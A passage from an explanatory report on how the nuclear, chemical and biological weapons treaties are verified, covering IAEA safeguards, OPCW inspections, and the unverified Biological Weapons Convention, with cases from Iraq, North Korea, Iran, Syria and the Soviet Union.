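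Inspectors also made nearly 3,000 visits in 2025, by the same count. They compare the plant's records with what the government reported, count items, take radiation readings and send samples to a laboratory. The glossary lists tricks they have to look out for, such as replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors leave. They can counter the borrowing by visiting both plants on the same day.

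How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly a government could turn the material into bomb parts. The glossary's estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. An annual check on plutonium metal would be nearly useless, because a government could finish a bomb long before the next visit.

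### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT at the start, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found that it matched Iraq's accounts. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council found a large secret enrichment programme, part of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The regular inspectors had missed it because they went only where Iraq had declared material, so they could confirm that its declaration was correct but not that it was complete.

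The IAEA began overhauling its methods in 1993, and in 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, which a state can sign on top of its safeguards agreement. A state that signs has to report on much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to see places outside the declared plants, usually at 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces to collect stray particles. The state may shield commercial secrets as long as the inspectors can still find out what they need to know.

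For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. In another 61, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared. A further 45 states had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in force, so the agency had much weaker means of finding a programme like Iraq's there.

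The protocol is voluntary, and some governments still prefer not to adopt it. The United States has proposed a nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia that would allow inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Even at such short notice, these inspections would not cover undeclared plants like the ones Iraq kept secret.

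### North Korea's exit

Four nuclear-armed states are outside the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so they have not violated it, but North Korea joined in 1985.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The IAEA's samples showed that it had done so several times, which meant it probably had more plutonium than it admitted. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and gave the required three months' notice that it was leaving the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal one day before the notice period ended, and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production. That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, on the grounds that it had already served 89 days of notice ten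 years earlier. It tested a bomb in 2006.

The inspectors had done their job, catching North Korea's false declaration 14 years before its first nuclear test. The outcome then depended on governments, which had no good way to force North Korea to comply. The agency has had nobody in the country since 2009, although the IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return among the agency's tasks.

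### Iran since the bombing

The treaty sets no limit on how far a party may enrich uranium, as long as it declares the work and lets inspectors in. Iran used this freedom to enrich uranium to 60%, far beyond what power stations need. It also failed for years to explain traces of undeclared nuclear material, which the IAEA discusses in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations.

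That same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material.

The attacks stopped all inspections. In September 2025 the IAEA (2025) announced an agreement with Iran on how to resume them, and by November its inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites, but they never got into the bombed ones. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. A memorandum in June was supposed to end the war and allowed 60 days to negotiate a final agreement, but the time ran out on 17 August without one, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal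 depends on U.S. behavior* (2026).

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that when the board met in November, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%. The main worry is Iran's stock of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, a figure given in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026). At 60%, that much uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but nobody has checked it for about a year and a half.

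Iran says inspections can't resume while the American president is threatening to attack its nuclear sites again. It also fears leaks, and complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. This is an extreme form of the transparency–security trade-off, because a location that Iran gives to the inspectors could end up on a target list. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle prevents a visit and that Iran is "stonewalling". Both sides may have a point, but Iran also has good reason to keep its enemies guessing about the uranium, regardless of its fears about inspectors.

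Bombing wrecked Iran's three known working enrichment plants, so Iran is further from being able to produce new enriched uranium. But the bombing also caused outsiders to lose track of the enriched uranium Iran already had.

Iran has not left the treaty. In September the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council told Al Jazeera that the decision on whether to leave would depend on American behaviour. The Russian magazine Profile reported that in November a member of parliament said withdrawal bills had been registered there and deputies were willing to pass them. If Iran did leave, its safeguards agreement would also end, and the agency would lose its legal right to ask about the uranium.

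### Unequal, but perhaps effective

The 2026 review conference failed because of a dispute over Iran, which centred on a line in the final draft stating that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association reported that the United States insisted on keeping the line. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The conference president then sought agreement on at least improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). No review conference has agreed on a substantive document since 2010, and the next conference is in 2031.

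Many non-nuclear states had a different grievance. During the negotiations the five recognised nuclear powers, who now agree on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Ireland, speaking for a group that includes Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, complained that the nuclear powers had shown too little flexibility. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, calls the conference a monument to "nuclear complacency".

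The complaint is much older than 2026. Indian officials used to call the treaty "nuclear apartheid". Non-nuclear states accept inspectors and a clear ban, while Article VI gives the nuclear powers no deadline for disarmament and nobody to check on them. The non-nuclear states once had some leverage because the treaty was due for renewal after 25 years, but in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology also agreed to trade with India, which had built the bomb and never joined, so a country that had kept its promises for 40 years could fairly ask what it had gained.

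The nuclear powers can point to a fall from about 70,000 warheads worldwide in 1986 to roughly 12,000 today. But most of that reduction came from cuts by Washington and Moscow, and no treaty has limited the size of either arsenal since New START expired.

The better defence is that the treaty slowed the spread of the bomb. Nine states hold nuclear weapons, not 25. South Africa gave up its own weapons, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet warheads on their soil to Russia. Several other states, including Sweden and Libya, abandoned their weapons programmes. North Korea is the only state that joined the treaty as a non-nuclear party and then built a bomb. Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, credits the treaty with a central role in preventing proliferation but concedes that disarmament has been far harder.

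It is difficult to say how much of this the treaty caused. Governments that didn't want a bomb had the least reason not to sign, so some of the low rate of cheating would be expected even if the treaty had no effect. American pressure was also a major cause. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while running a secret weapons programme, and dropped the programme only after Washington put the alliance in question. Still, the treaty gave Washington a promise to hold South Korea to, and inspections make it riskier for a government to start such a programme at home, so the treaty probably helped.

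The treaty may have both slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and entrenched the inequality between states that have them and states that don't. The five nuclear powers had a strong interest in enforcing a rule that exempted them, which probably made it more effective. So far, resentment of this inequality has not driven any state out of the treaty. North Korea did not leave over disarmament, and Iran's threats to leave are about being bombed. But the resentment has made new obligations harder to agree. Brazil and Egypt have long refused to sign the Additional Protocol, partly arguing that they should not accept more inspections while other states keep their weapons.

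## The Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspectorate

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to every member. The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons, but the convention required the United States and Russia to declare and destroy their chemical weapons, just as Albania did. The two big holders had already agreed in 1990 to stop production and destroy most of their stocks, and negotiators in Geneva finished the wider treaty two years later. Only four states are outside it. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan never signed, and Israel signed but has not ratified.

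Nuclear inspectors can track uranium and plutonium, but chemical weapons have no comparable chokepoint. Their ingredients are also used to make plastics, pesticides, ink and medicines, and factories produce some of these ingredients by the million tonnes. Banning them would have shut down much of the chemical industry.

### Banning a purpose

The negotiators banned chemicals according to their intended purpose, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Under Article II, every toxic chemical and every ingredient for making one is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical attack and law enforcement.

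Thiodiglycol is a solvent in ballpoint ink and an ingredient of mustard gas. An ink company can lawfully own 20 tonnes of it, but an army can't own any to make mustard gas. Although outsiders can't observe a buyer's intentions, they can often judge whether the quantity fits a lawful use. A company that buys ten times as much thiodiglycol as its ink sales require would need to explain the excess.

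The criterion also covers chemicals that nobody had thought of as weapons when the treaty was written. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine. This toxin comes from a South American frog, and chemists have also made it since the 1990s in the search for new painkillers. It is not on any of the treaty's lists. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the organisation's head recounts replying that any toxic chemical, natural or synthetic, is a chemical weapon if someone uses it to kill or harm people.

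Whether a chemical is legal can depend on who is using it. Police may fire tear gas at rioters, for example, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. One reason is that troops attacked with tear gas might mistake it for a deadlier chemical and retaliate with one.

Each government has to apply the ban to its own companies and citizens, and many have not passed all the laws needed to do so. According to the OPCW (2026), 131 of the 193 parties have all the basic legislation, 36 have some of it, and 26 have none or haven't reported any.

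### Three schedules and a fourth category

The general purpose criterion defines what is illegal, but inspectors also need to know where to look. The treaty therefore has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and a fourth category for other plants that make organic chemicals. These determine what governments must report and what inspectors can visit. A chemical that isn't on any schedule, such as chlorine, can still be a weapon.

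| Category | Examples | Open to inspection | Minimum notice | Longest inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Every declared production facility | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Above 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
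| Other chemical production facilities | Plants making unlisted organic chemicals | Above 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |

These figures come from *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for businesses by the UK National Authority (UKNA), which handles the treaty in Britain. *Verification*, by India's equivalent office (NACWC), gives the same thresholds.

Schedule 1 chemicals have few uses except as weapons, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 chemicals have killed people in war but also have large civilian markets. Phosgene, for example, caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make polyurethane foam.

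The fourth category exists because a plant's equipment can matter more than its current product. A plant that makes pesticides or drug ingredients in batches, changing product every few weeks, may be easier to convert to nerve agents than a huge plant that can make only phosgene. The rules are stricter for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are found in sarin (phosphorus and fluorine), VX (phosphorus and sulphur) and mustard gas (sulphur). A plant must declare such a chemical once it makes 30 tonnes a year, but inspectors can visit only if it makes more than 200 tonnes.

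This category now gets most of the attention. Of the 200 industry inspections planned for 2025, 130 were for these other plants.

### How the chemical industry shaped the rules

Chemical companies cared a great deal about the treaty's details, because a competitor could learn a lot from a plant's temperatures, catalysts or customer list. The main American, European and Japanese trade associations advised the negotiators during the 1980s, and industry representatives backed a ban at a 1989 conference in Canberra. Governments also held trial inspections at working plants, where companies learned which requests threatened their secrets and which were only a nuisance.

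Chemical companies had commercial reasons to help with the treaty. Iraq had used chemicals from Western suppliers to gas Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians, which was bad publicity for the industry, and a single treaty was easier to comply with than many different export controls. The treaty also restricts trade with countries that don't join. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the American chemical industry's trade association warned that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in sales.

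Many of the limits on inspectors protect trade secrets. Plants in the fourth category declare their output of phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine chemicals as a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, and don't describe their manufacturing processes. Inspectors can ask only for information they need to check compliance. Random visits to fourth-category plants could not start until the treaty's fourth year.

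The biggest argument was over inspections of suspicious sites. In 1984 Vice-President George H. W. Bush took a draft to Geneva that allowed short-notice inspections with no right of refusal. The Soviet Union was not expected to agree, but it accepted the principle in 1987. American officials then had to consider admitting foreign inspectors to US weapons laboratories and private companies, and by 1991 the United States was arguing for weaker rules.

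The compromise was managed access, which British officials had tried out at their own military sites. The host must let inspectors in but may limit what they see, as long as it shows in some other way that it is complying. UKNA lists several methods. A company can cover a machine with a sheet, log off its computers, or limit how many inspectors enter a room. If it has 20 filing cabinets, it can let the inspectors choose one to open. They have only a 5% chance of picking a particular cabinet, but the company can't know in advance which one to clean out. UKNA advises companies to use these methods sparingly, because inspectors get suspicious of a host who covers everything.

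The United States kept further exemptions for itself. Its law forbids inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis and allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. These exemptions probably weaken the treaty more than managed access does, since other governments can cite them to justify their own refusals.

### One plant, from declaration to report

A hypothetical plant in northern England makes 2,000 tonnes a year of triphenyl phosphate, a flame retardant for plastics. The chemical isn't on any of the convention's schedules, but it contains phosphorus and the plant makes far more than 200 tonnes a year, so the company has to declare the plant and inspectors may visit.

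Early each year the company reports the previous year's production to UKNA. The report gives the site's name, owner and address, the type of product and the production range. UKNA has until 31 March to send the national declaration to The Hague. In 2025 it did so on 18 March, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

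The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) selects plants with an algorithm that considers how risky each one looks from its declaration and when inspectors last visited. If it selects a British plant, it notifies the UK National Authority at least 120 hours before the inspectors reach the plant, and the Authority phones the company. Two to four inspectors fly into one of six approved airports. British officials check the inspectors' United Nations passports, orders and equipment, which travels in sealed bags. The officials have 12 hours to get the inspectors to the plant.

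A manager then briefs the inspectors for up to three hours, because they arrive knowing very little about what happens inside. After agreeing on a plan, the inspectors walk through the production area, control room, laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment plant and any disused buildings. They can ask staff to explain or demonstrate things, but they don't operate the equipment themselves.

The inspectors check whether the declaration is accurate and whether anyone is making Schedule 1 chemicals. They are unlikely to find direct evidence of weapons production, so they look for indirect signs. UKNA's checklist for companies lists some of these, including corrosion-resistant reactors, air filters, vapour detectors, security fences and the medicines in the first aid room. An innocent plant may have several of them, but a flame retardant factory with all of them and a large supply of nerve agent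 antidote would be much harder to explain.

At this plant, the inspectors then check only that last year's invoices, stock counts and production logs support the declared output. At a plant with scheduled chemicals, they also do a mass balance, which works like the IAEA's accounts for nuclear material. If an ink company starts the year with 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol, buys 40 and uses 38, it should have 7 left. If it has only 4 tonnes, then 3 are missing. Bad bookkeeping or a spill could explain the gap, but the inspectors will want evidence.

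Inspections occasionally include sampling. Plant staff collect the sample while the inspectors watch, and the inspectors normally analyse it on site. Their instruments can run in a mode that reports only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so they can check for nerve agents without learning the company's recipe. Britain had one such inspection at an organic chemicals plant in 2024 and one in 2025.

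The inspectors have 24 hours for all this and another 24 to write up preliminary findings. The company can correct the draft and ask the inspectors to remove sensitive details. Both sides then sign it, and British officials check that the inspectors have wiped their hard drives. The final report usually follows within two weeks.

Most problems are small, such as an old address or a miscounted production unit, and the company fixes them in its next declaration. Inspectors label more serious problems, such as failure to declare a plant, "issues requiring further attention". The worst result, which is very rare, is an "uncertainty", meaning that missing records or locked doors kept the inspectors from confirming that the site was complying. An uncertainty makes the whole country look non-compliant, even though it doesn't prove that there is a weapons programme. In Britain, the company could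 also face prosecution.

### How much of the industry inspectors see

Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year. It planned 200 a year for 2024 and 2025. In its latest budget, the OPCW (2025) approved 210 for 2026 and 241 again for 2027. The Indian delegation's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) objected to the figure of 210, even though India is one of the countries inspectors visit most.

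About 5,000 plants worldwide are open to inspection, so 210 visits would reach around 4% of them. The figures are similar for Britain, where 66 organisations declared production of unlisted organic chemicals in 2025 and inspectors visited three sites. If every plant had the same 4.5% chance of a visit each year, a plant would have a 63% chance of going ten years without one. An operator who planned to misuse a plant for only a few months would be unlikely to face a routine inspection in that time.

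The chance of a visit also depends on the country. For a country with N declared sites in Schedule 3 and the fourth category, the treaty limits inspections of those sites each year to:

3 + 0.05 × N, or 20, whichever is lower

A country reaches the maximum of 20 inspections a year at 340 sites. India had 20 in both 2014 and 2017. A country with 2,000 sites would also get at most 20, so each site would be about a sixth as likely to be inspected as one in a country with 340. The limit spares large chemical industries from constant visits, but it also means that inspectors see the smallest share of sites in the countries that have the most.

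Inspectors also need declarations to arrive on time, and many arrive late. Ninety states had activities to declare for 2024, and 21 missed the deadline, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Belgium filed one day late and Kuwait 364 days late. For 2025, 66 states with activities to declare filed on time, down from 69 the year before.

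The OPCW does this with about 500 staff and a 2026 budget of €82.9 million, of which €33.2 million is for verification. Thirty-two parties are behind on their payments.

Its record on declared weapons is much better. Eight states declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the latest deadline the treaty allowed. The delay was embarrassing, but nobody seriously suspected the country of wanting to keep the weapons. It was late because it had trouble destroying them safely and because communities near the depots objected to incinerators.

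### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only declared plants, and a government making chemical weapons would probably do it somewhere else. A challenge inspection can go anywhere. Once a party requests one, the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it by a three-quarters vote.

The suspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It then has up to 108 hours after their arrival to give them access, and the two sides may argue over the boundary of the site during that time. A government could therefore have about five days between the first warning and the inspectors' entry. Inspectors can watch the exits during the wait, so removing a large stockpile would be risky. Cleaning a small laboratory would be easier, although some traces of nerve agents can last for years.

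No party has ever requested a challenge inspection. The accuser would probably have to reveal some of its intelligence, and if the inspectors found nothing, the accused would look innocent. The suspected state might also retaliate by demanding access to a sensitive site in the accuser's country. The threat of an inspection could plausibly have deterred cheating in the 1990s, but governments have since had strong suspicions about Syria and Russia and still made no request, so a state considering cheating today has less reason to worry.

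OPCW staff need a request from a party to the convention before they can investigate, as the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) points out. For example, by March 2026 the OPCW had received no sufficiently supported request for further action on alleged chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, so the matter stayed with the governments.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

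Syria joined the convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. Foreign ships had taken the last of these out of the country by mid-2014, during a civil war, which left Assad's forces with fewer chemical weapons.

But Syria had not declared everything, and chemical attacks continued. OPCW experts found gaps in the declaration almost immediately and spent more than a decade asking about them. By March 2026 they had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of agents and munitions.

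More inspection rights would not necessarily have solved this. The 2013 decision on Syria already let inspectors visit undeclared sites that other parties identified, which the OPCW can't do on its own elsewhere. Inspectors still depended on Syrian officials for documents, interviews and safe passage through a war zone. They could show that the declaration was wrong, but they couldn't make the government correct it, and Russia protected Assad in the Security Council. The parties imposed a mild punishment for Syria's gas attacks on civilians, suspending its voting rights in 2021.

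The inspectors made real progress only after Assad fell in December 2024. The new government invited them in and gave them more than 50,000 pages of documents. More than 100 sites may have been involved in Syria's old chemical weapons programme, and the OPCW had visited just over 20 of them by early 2026.

In June a senior UN official told the Security Council that inspectors had found a large undeclared cache, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). The parties restored Syria's vote in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). In August Syria destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In November Syria announced that it had also destroyed a first chemical missile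 under OPCW verification (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, state news agency, 2026).

Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In August 2025 former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The inspectors asked the authorities not to move them, but the area was too dangerous to visit until January, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they didn't know where the cylinders were, then said they had gone to a scrapyard in December. The inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that may have come from them. Syria says it is investigating.

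Money is another problem. The 2026 budget puts only €438,498 into a special fund for the Syria mission, which relies mainly on voluntary donations.

### The Novichok poisonings

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, someone put a Novichok nerve agent on the front door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in Salisbury, England. Skripal and his daughter survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that summer after handling a discarded perfume bottle containing the same poison. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

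The British accusation could be true even if Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Inspectors had checked the weapons Russia declared, but an assassin needs only a tiny amount of nerve agent. A small secret laboratory could make that much, which is far less than routine inspections are designed to detect.

At Britain's request, the OPCW sent a team to collect samples, and its designated laboratories confirmed that Britain had identified the poison correctly. The team had no mandate to say who had used it. Britain could have requested a challenge inspection in Russia but didn't. By then, anyone responsible would have had plenty of time to remove the evidence.

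The Soviet Union developed Novichok agents in secret, and they were not on the treaty's schedules, although the general purpose criterion already made it illegal to use them to kill. In 2019 the parties added several to Schedule 1, the first change to the schedules since the treaty began. When Navalny fell ill in August 2020, OPCW laboratories found a Novichok-type agent in his samples. It was closely related to the newly listed agents but was not itself on the schedules. Lists will always have gaps like this, so the treaty needs its broad definition of a chemical weapon.

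### Who may name the attacker

For some years the OPCW and the United Nations had a joint team that could name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. After a chemical attack in Salisbury and another in Syria, Britain called a special meeting of the convention's parties, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify attackers in Syria. The proposal got 77% of the votes cast, above the two-thirds the treaty requires.

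The resulting team has blamed Syrian government forces in four reports and Islamic State in one. The latest report, from January 2026, concerns an attack on Kafr Zeita in October 2016. The team spent almost two years on the case and found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder onto a cave system, injuring 35 people. The new Syrian government gave the investigators access and documents. The finding came more than nine years after the attack, which is slow for a deterrent, but prosecutors may still be able to use it.

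The vote divided the parties. Russia and its allies rejected the new power, and China still complains that voting is replacing consensus. At a side event during the parties' 2025 conference, a senior Chinese diplomat said that "calling for a vote is increasingly defaulted to", according to China Daily (2025). But requiring consensus would have let the accused state's allies block the investigation, as Russia had already done in the Security Council.

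The 2018 decision created a permanent means of naming attackers only for Syria. In any other country, the parties would have to agree on one for each case. OPCW teams have visited Ukraine three times at Kyiv's request and confirmed CS, a common tear gas, in several samples from the battlefield. Its use there as a method of warfare would violate the convention, but the teams had no mandate to say which army had used it.

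Ukraine therefore conducted its own investigation, with OPCW support, and the OPCW published the results in November 2026 at Ukraine's request. Ukraine blames Russian troops for a CS attack near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024 (Ukrinform, *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS*). The OPCW found that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met OPCW standards, while Russia's envoy claimed that the 79-page report relied on a fabricated social media post (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine’s own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). The OPCW's support makes the report more credible, but a judgement about how Ukraine handled evidence is weaker than an independent finding that Russia was responsible. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 similar cases, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

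Russia accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals too, and in July 2025 it asked the OPCW for a technical visit of its own. The two sides were still discussing the legal and technical details in March 2026. In November the Russian newspaper Izvestia reported that Moscow expected the experts to come in 2027.

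## The Biological Weapons Convention and its missing verification

The OPCW employs about 500 people to run the chemical convention, while the Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of four, one more than before 2022. The unit's staff organise meetings, collect annual reports from governments and encourage more states to join, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's background paper on the convention (2025), but they don't inspect anything.

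The lack of verification hasn't kept states from joining. The unit counts 189 parties, as does China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives 190, which appears to be a mistake. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have never signed.

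### What the treaty bans

The parties promise in Article I never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic means preventing disease, as vaccines do. Toxins are poisons made by living things, so ricin, which comes from castor beans, falls under both this treaty and the chemical one. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such germs or toxins in war.

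Article I defines what it bans by purpose, as does the general purpose criterion in the chemical convention, which came twenty years later. Since Article I was written, biologists have learned to edit genomes and build viruses from scratch, and nobody has had to amend it to cover the results.

The chemical convention lists controlled chemicals and sets quantity thresholds for them, but the biological convention sets no quantities. A laboratory may keep a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine, and each government decides how much is justified. Quantity limits would also be less useful here, because microbes reproduce. The IAEA can ask where 8 kg of plutonium went, but a biologist can grow a large stock from a small sample and destroy it before an inspector arrives.

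Article I doesn't mention the use of biological weapons, which the Geneva Protocol had already banned in 1925. In 1996 the parties agreed that the convention effectively bans use too. Other articles oblige them to destroy any weapons they have, not to help anyone else get them, and to pass the national laws this requires. In Article X, the parties promise the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. This provision resembles the NPT's promise on nuclear energy, and it causes much of the trouble in today's negotiations.

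### When one party suspects another

A party that suspects a breach can ask for consultations under Article V. Cuba did this in 1997, when it accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft. The parties met, and the British chairman reported that they could not reach a definite conclusion, partly because so much time had passed.

Russia tried next, in 2022, when it asked the United States and Ukraine about laboratories in Ukraine that had received American money. Russia found the answers unsatisfactory, and that October it became the first party to complain to the Security Council under Article VI, according to UNODA. It wanted the Council to set up an investigation, but only China voted with it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and ten members abstained.

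Even if Russia had won the nine votes it needed, the United States could have vetoed the investigation, just as Russia can veto any investigation of itself. Article VI is therefore close to useless against the five permanent members or a state one of them protects.

Most Western governments regarded Russia's claims about Ukraine as disinformation, but Ukraine could not invite in an inspectorate whose findings Russia had agreed in advance to respect. Without verification, an innocent government has no good way to clear its name under this treaty, a problem people tend to overlook.

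The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged attack without asking the Security Council. This power exists outside the convention and covers only the use of weapons, so it doesn't allow inspections of a secret laboratory. The Secretary-General has no permanent inspectors for these investigations, and no Secretary-General has yet used the power for a suspected biological attack.

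The convention's parties introduced annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, in 1986. Each government is supposed to report by 15 April on its main research laboratories, biodefence work, vaccine plants, unusual disease outbreaks and any past weapons programme. As of September 2025, the record for one year was 113 reports, from about 60% of the parties. For the following round, 108 had already come in, so the record was likely to be broken.

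Reporting has improved. Until 2021, fewer than half the parties had reported in any year, according to *BWC confidence building measures*. The reports are "politically binding", but governments disagree about whether that obliges them to file or only encourages them. Nobody is responsible for summarising or checking the reports.

Whether a country files a report is weak evidence of whether it complies with the treaty. Many small countries have little to declare and few officials to prepare a report, and the Soviet Union took part from the first round in 1987 while running the largest biological weapons programme in history.

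### Why governments accepted a ban without inspectors

The United States had been making biological weapons since the Second World War. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that it would stop and destroy its stocks, and three months later he extended the decision to toxins. His advisers doubted that the weapons were very useful, because germs take days to make people ill, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and an epidemic might reach the attacker's own troops. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the country would use them if anyone attacked it with germs.

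The United States also wanted a ban because biological weapons were cheap compared with nuclear ones, and poorer countries could learn from American research how to make them. It already had thousands of nuclear warheads, so it had little to gain from spreading that knowledge.

Britain, which had given up its own offensive work in the 1950s, had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union and many other countries wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time. Britain argued that governments would not give up chemical weapons, which armies had used on a large scale, without a reliable way to check on each other. British officials thought real verification was impossible for biological weapons but a ban was worth having anyway. Their draft still let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks.

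In March 1971 the Soviet Union agreed to a separate treaty. It opposed foreign inspections, as it did in the SALT talks of the same period. The draft that the two superpowers put forward that August dropped the investigations Britain had proposed and sent all complaints to the Security Council. Nixon's government accepted this fairly easily. The United States had already disarmed, so even if the Soviet Union broke the treaty, it would be no worse off than without one.

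After deciding to handle biological and chemical weapons separately, governments signed an unverified ban on biological weapons, which they thought they could do without. They spent another twenty years arguing about inspectors before they gave up chemical weapons.

### The Soviet programme

Soviet leaders approved a big expansion of their biological weapons work in 1973, the year after they signed the convention. They put much of it under a new organisation called Biopreparat, which outwardly made drugs and vaccines for civilians. The defence ministry kept its own laboratories. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people. Even if that is too high, the programme certainly involved tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. Soviet officials told their scientists that the Americans had only pretended to end their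 own programme.

The first big clue was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. When American officials asked about it the next year, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Soviet doctors repeated this story on a tour of the United States in 1988 and persuaded some of the American scientists who heard them. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then found that, on a single day in April, most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

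Western governments learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, and Alibek moved to the United States three years later. Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive work in 1992. Russia let American and British teams visit some civilian sites but never opened its main military laboratories.

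The Soviet Union had helped write the convention and was one of its three depositary governments. The convention made it no easier to discover what the Soviets were doing. Satellites could photograph their plants, but a vaccine plant looks much the same from above as a weapons plant. American analysts had suspicions for years and could not prove them.

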